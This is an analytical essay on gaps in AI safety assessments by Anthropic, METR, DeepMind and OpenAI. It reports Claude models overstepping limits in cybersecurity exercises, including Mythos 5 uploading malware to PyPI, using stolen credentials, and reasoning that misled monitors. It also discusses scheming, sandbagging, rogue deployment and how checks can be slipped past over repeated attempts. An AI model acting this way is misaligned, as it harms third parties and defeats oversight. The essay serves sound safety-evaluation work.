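He also points out that part of Claim 5 relies on Claim 7. To argue that it could contain irreversible harm, Anthropic narrows the possibilities to a model running without oversight inside the company or outside it, and cites Claim 7 for support. So if the list is incomplete, the estimate for the threats it does cover may also be too low.

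The eight pathways stayed essentially the same from February to August, while Anthropic's models improved considerably, especially between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The list may have stayed the same because it was already thorough, or because people who start from an existing list tend to think of the same things. A more capable model may have options that nobody needed to consider for a weaker one.

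### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports. METR (2025) obtained additional evidence from Anthropic for its review of the pilot and agreed that the risk was very low. The February report has a section on automated research, a separate threat model in which AI speeds up technical progress dangerously. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the published version.

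In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They also thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing material that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

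This verdict concerns the whole assessment, but it has consequences for Claim 7. Limited capability is one of the few reasons for low risk that also apply to unlisted pathways, since a model too weak to carry out the eight plans is probably too weak for most others of similar difficulty. If that is the main reason, the risk from unlisted pathways may be low even though the list is incomplete. But as models improve, this protection will weaken for listed and unlisted pathways at the same time. A developer could then strengthen its defenses against the eight listed pathways while the risk from the others grew unobserved.

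The doubt about detection matters because much of Anthropic's evidence consists of problems it looked for and did not find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if the methods would detect a high risk 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if they would detect it 30% of the time. The detection rate could be lower still for a pathway nobody thought of, although general monitoring might catch it.

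METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much more nonpublic information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Each of METR's 2026 reviews of the Risk Reports covered one section. A reviewer can find weaknesses in that section but can't establish that the report needs no others. Mowshowitz, for example, found it odd that the August report did not include cyberattacks among its main threat models. The list of threat models, one level above the list of pathways, also leaves some threats out.

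In February, Anthropic said it was concentrating on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks, though it considered others important too. It then judged the risk low for each priority threat model and, with this in mind, concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. The ratings cover only the listed threats, but a cost-benefit test has to count harm from the unlisted ones too. The conclusion therefore also assumes that this harm isn't large enough to outweigh the benefits.

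### Exclusions and claims of low risk

METR also had to limit the scope of its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered *rogue deployments*, in which agents operate without their developer's permission or oversight. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automated summary, METR found that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have made one highly robust.

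METR marked the indirect undermining of human control as out of scope. This seems to mean harm that needs no rogue deployment, such as an agent doing its assigned research in a way that misleads the people who rely on it. If so, METR left out the kind of danger that Anthropic lists first and concentrated on one that Anthropic lists sixth. The two assessments can't substitute for each other, even though both concern misaligned AI inside AI companies.

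Like any scope limit, a declared exclusion leaves the excluded risk unknown. Suppose an assessor estimates a 0.4% chance of catastrophe through rogue deployment and then has to write something about indirect undermining. The assessor's wording affects what readers may conclude about the two risks together.

| What the assessor writes about indirect undermining | What follows for the two risks together |
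|---|---|
| "We did not assess it." | At least 0.4%, with no upper limit |
| "We estimate it at under 0.1%." | Under 0.5% |
| "It is much smaller than the risk we assessed." | Somewhat above 0.4% |
| Nothing | At least 0.4%, and readers can't tell whether she considered it |

The mistake is easy to make because summaries report results without their limits. "Agents could not have sustained a robust rogue deployment" becomes "agents inside AI companies could not yet do serious damage", which also covers everything METR left out. Readers can also make the opposite mistake. The URIBurner summary mentions the exclusion but describes indirect undermining as "a significant uncharacterized risk". The exclusion shows that METR did not characterize the risk, but calling it significant requires separate evidence.

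Exclusions can also change between editions of the same report. Anthropic's February threat model included harm from "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", although the final rating referred only to misaligned actions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Mythos Preview, excluded honest mistakes from its threat model, as did the August report. The lists of pathways barely differ, because the change is in what counts as misbehavior along each pathway.

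This affects how to read the most widely reported change in the August report, in which Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Since the August threat model was narrower in this respect, the two ratings don't measure quite the same thing. The risk including honest mistakes may have risen by more than the ratings suggest, or by less.

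The August report also excludes models by date. Anthropic published it on August 14, but it covers only models that existed by July 15. Anyone who applied its low-risk rating to a model released in September would be applying it to a model that Anthropic had not assessed.

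## How have omissions in safety assessments come to light, and what did they change?

Rereading a list of pathways cannot reveal the ones it leaves out. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) drew up their own list and compared it with the developer's argument.

### A premise about stealth

Google DeepMind published its safety case in 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

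1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and where it is operating.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind tested the second premise with tasks designed to measure the two abilities. The first premise is a closed-world assumption because it assumes there are no routes to severe harm that require less than both abilities. Testing Gemini can't support this premise, since it is about the routes rather than the model.

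DeepMind supported the stealth requirement with an analogy to employees. It argued that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, because oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging their companies. DeepMind labeled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting the claim.

A search for counterexamples then turned up two incidents that caused major damage without exceptional stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change went out through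 a privileged channel after ordinary controls failed.

Whether these incidents refute the premise depends on what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind's paper doesn't define. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harm as harm significant for humanity, and left it to society to decide which harms qualify. The reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's outage meets that threshold, but Knight Capital's loss does not. DeepMind could set a threshold high enough to exclude both, but its safety case would rule out fewer harms.

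### Does the narrower scope answer the objection?

DeepMind could reply that its case covered only misalignment, whereas both incidents were honest mistakes. Barrett and colleagues interpret the case's scope in much the same way, although its main claim is worded broadly. They also warn that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm. If DeepMind meant to cover only misalignment, that danger falls outside the case and doesn't refute it.

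The reply's defense of the stealth requirement is weaker. DeepMind judged how much stealth a model needs by what people under oversight supposedly can't do. If an honest employee can get a disastrous update past ordinary controls, a model aiming for the same result could submit the same update. It would have to choose the right update and make it look routine, but it might not need the skill of the best human saboteurs.

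Stealth matters more when a model needs several attempts. Suppose a company's checks catch 99% of harmful changes. If the company mistakes each one it catches for carelessness and lets the model keep trying, the model has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts. If the company shuts the model down after the first one it catches, the chance is 1%. DeepMind's premise is therefore more plausible at a company that investigates every harmful change it catches than at one that only fixes the problem.

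DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, has separate categories for misuse, automated machine learning research and misalignment. None covers a combination, such as a criminal using a model that is also scheming. The framework also leaves out harm from mistakes and from many interacting AI agents, both of which DeepMind's research discusses.

Another omission matters even if misalignment is the only concern. DeepMind gave no *system model*, a description of what the safety case covers and how its parts work together. It did not say whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. Even a clumsy model could do far more damage with access to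 those products.

The review reduced what anyone could conclude from DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it did not find that the model was dangerous. The reviewers rated the stealth tests as moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but as only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached similar verdicts on situational awareness.

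They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or had published it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards of a deployment decision, which would be too strict for a research exercise. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, which made their criticism possible.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

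Developers often hire contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, its *blocking classifiers* had not run on any traffic from the platforms it used for this work. These classifiers check conversations and stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

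A software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never received a record of suspicious conversations. They could not tell from an empty review queue alone whether nobody had asked for anything dangerous or conversations were not being checked.

Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to screen the contractors, and many of the vendors' procedures could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

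To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on the platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Number that staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

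The evidence is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. Finding no misuse in 30 of the 378 transcripts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with misuse in about 34 of the 378. Anthropic also thought an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as cover, and a dangerous request from someone in that job looks like ordinary work.

The February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic retroactively raised the February rating from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, places this change in the category for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

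Discovering a gap in a safety assessment can justify a higher risk rating even if a search finds no misuse, because the gap is also evidence about the checks that missed it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company's checks are good and a 20% chance that they are poor. Good checks leave a 5% chance of a serious unnoticed gap each year, and poor checks leave a 50% chance. Before anyone finds a gap, the chance of one in a given year is 14%. After one is found, the probability that the checks are poor rises to 71%, and the chance of another gap the next year rises to 37%. Much of the added risk belongs in the part of the estimate that covers unidentified problems, because nobody knows where the next gap is.

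Anthropic already knew of one other failure on the same platforms. After an outside tip in April 2026, it confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

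### The transcripts outside the search

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises. Mowshowitz says events at OpenAI prompted the search that found these incidents, and argues that Anthropic's failure to notice them earlier should reduce confidence in its monitoring.

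That search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the transcripts, and the agent missed another set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents. The missing transcripts included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026.

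In a September post, Anthropic described a much broader search.

| | First search | Broader search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 141,000 | About 481 million |
| Selection | Cybersecurity exercises in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible | All of its Frontier Red Team's transcripts, many other evaluations, training environments, subagent logs and more |
| Method | Agentic search | A scan for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged |
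| Assumption about the rest | Transcripts outside the selection contain no such incident | Transcripts with no sign of internet access contain no such incident |
| Result | Three incidents | The four known incidents, and no others as severe |

The broader search no longer relied on anyone's belief about which exercises had been connected to the internet. It could still miss an incident if the first scan overlooked a connection or Claude misjudged what had happened. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would find all four about one time in 20. All four came from exercises built by the same partner, so they are a poor test of whether the search can find other kinds of incident.

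There is some reason to worry about Claude's judgment. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The broader search found this incident, but other reasoning might have misled it.

The search was also limited in severity and scope. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behavior, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a fee or an access token to reach data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so even a perfect search for unintended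 access could miss the incident.

Network traffic records would help here because they can show connections even if nobody expected them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar asked about network logs and whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before July 23.

### From an operational failure to misalignment

A closer analysis of the first three of the four incidents changed Anthropic's explanation of them. In July, the company had called them closer to operational failures. In its written reasoning, Claude had regularly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic had concluded that Claude believed this. In effect, Anthropic had assumed that the reasoning left out nothing important.

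In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later edited the evidence and reran the model from several points in the transcript. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

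Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It still found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

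Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and couldn't be solved within its permitted scope. The company has added one and expects that other gaps remain. Anthropic also chose the higher misalignment rating in the August report because of disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but the disclosures had made it less certain.

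### Independent pathway analysis

Engineers in other industries have learned to expect such omissions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in verification, the step that checks whether a system meets its safety requirements. They trace every assurance failure in such accidents to *requirements validation*, which checks whether the requirements deal with every hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

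They also warn against drawing a system's boundary so narrowly that it includes the equipment or algorithm but leaves out the people and services around it. Even if Anthropic's classifiers worked perfectly on all the traffic they checked, its February rating would still have been too low, because the contractors' traffic never reached the classifiers.

One remedy is for reviewers to work out how a system could cause harm before they read the developer's list. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each reviewer start alone, so that the group doesn't settle on the same ideas too early. Their analysis included *precursor pathways*, in which one model weakens a company's defenses and a later model does the damage. This weakening can also happen unintentionally, when people rely too heavily on AI and stop checking its work.

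This kind of analysis is good at finding routes to harm that contradict an assumption, as the CrowdStrike example did, but much worse at finding facts hidden inside a company. An outside reviewer might have thought of a contractor asking for help with a weapon, but could hardly have guessed that a setting had turned off the classifiers. Staff could have found this by sending a harmless test request, designed to trigger the classifiers, through every route to the model, but only if their list of routes included the feedback platforms.

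Access to internal records helps with this problem. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the August report to work from, and they expect different terms for future reviews. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to transcripts, including some from outside the incident period, and to let employees share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks.

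Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the August report's misalignment section with internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, the model found that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it considered among the most informative about alignment. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. This kind of review can find what a company knows but leaves out of its report, though it is less likely to find what the company never recorded. In this case, the reviewer was also one of the models under assessment.

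### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case. In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, reviewers check each claim, argument and piece of evidence for defeaters. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. For a safety-critical system, someone has to assess any remaining doubt and explicitly accept the risk.

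Suppose a developer claims that its classifiers block requests for help with biological weapons.

| Defeater | How to investigate it |
|---|---|
| Some requests never reach a classifier | Send a test request through every route |
| People can disguise their requests | Have skilled testers try |
| Someone could turn off a classifier without anyone noticing | Raise an alarm when a conversation has no classifier result |

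The third check raises an alarm when a record is missing, instead of counting the absence as a sign of safety. It could have exposed Anthropic's gap even if nobody had made a dangerous request, as long as the alarm did not depend on the logging that the setting turned off.

DeepMind had listed several defeaters, or reasons its argument might fail, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the resulting risk nor explained why it was acceptable. They also raised the possibility of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If a model that lacks stealth ability and a stealthy model that hides its ability both fail a stealth test 95% of the time, a failure doesn't help to tell them apart.

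Defeaters attach to steps that someone has written down, so reviewers who look for them can miss a step that was left out. Reviewers can partly make up for this by building a *counter-case*, an argument that the system has not been shown to be safe. One of the three counter-cases in the DeepMind review is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organization that builds and runs it. Anthropic's gap is an example, because the company had built the classifiers but went eleven months without noticing that they weren't running on the contractors' traffic.

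The DeepMind review is only limited evidence that Assurance 2.0 finds more omissions than ordinary criticism. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, and the team began with an unstructured reading that may have revealed some of the same problems. The exercise took about four person-months. Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence more formally and found the discussion valuable but the results not directly useful.

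### Conditions for expiry

A safety case that is right when written can become wrong a few months later. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below a danger threshold, models developed before the next regular test will too. But developers are working to improve some of the abilities being tested, because users benefit from a model that understands its situation. Barrett and colleagues therefore want a safety case to state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

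DeepMind could, for example, declare that its case expires if a model passes one of the stealth tests or gains access to the system that distributes Android updates. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report did something similar, giving examples of events that would undermine its main claims.

Expiry conditions help with changes that someone has thought of and is measuring, but not with a problem that was there from the start. When Anthropic published its February rating, its classifier gap was already about nine months old, so no later change made that rating wrong. Having the rating expire if classifiers flagged dangerous traffic would not have helped either, because nobody received the flags.

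### Tracing claims to requirements

Developers publish *system cards* that describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, but the cards often report what the developer did without stating what the model had to achieve. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues inferred requirements from OpenAI's card for GPT-5. Two researchers collected 74 claims and wrote down the requirement that each seemed to address. With a third expert, they merged similar ones and clarified ambiguous terms, leaving 22 requirements.

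In the results, 29 of OpenAI's claims supported one requirement, on biological and chemical capabilities, while only one claim supported the requirement that GPT-5 "shall be fair". A more serious danger may need more evidence, so the imbalance isn't necessarily a mistake, but it does give readers a reason to ask whether one claim about fairness is enough.

Some requirements turned out to be too vague to test. One was that OpenAI would continue research on signs of emotional dependency and psychological distress. A company can meet that requirement without making its model safer. At least five others require GPT-5 to do better than earlier models, for example by hallucinating less often. If the earlier models were not good enough, a better score doesn't establish that GPT-5 is.

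The list also depends on interpretation. Khuu and colleagues decided that an unfair model need not be deceptive, so they did not count a test for bias as evidence about deception. Other researchers could reasonably decide otherwise and find a different pattern of gaps.

The method starts from claims, so it can't identify a requirement that no claim relates to. One of the 22 requirements is to reduce sycophancy, which OpenAI had not measured in its launch tests for the GPT-4o update earlier that year. If the GPT-5 card hadn't mentioned sycophancy either, tracing its claims would not have revealed the omission. The researchers partly addressed this by sorting the requirements into an existing classification of AI risks, where the misinformation category contained only one requirement. Sorting them this way would have exposed an empty category, but not a danger missing from both the card and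 the classification.
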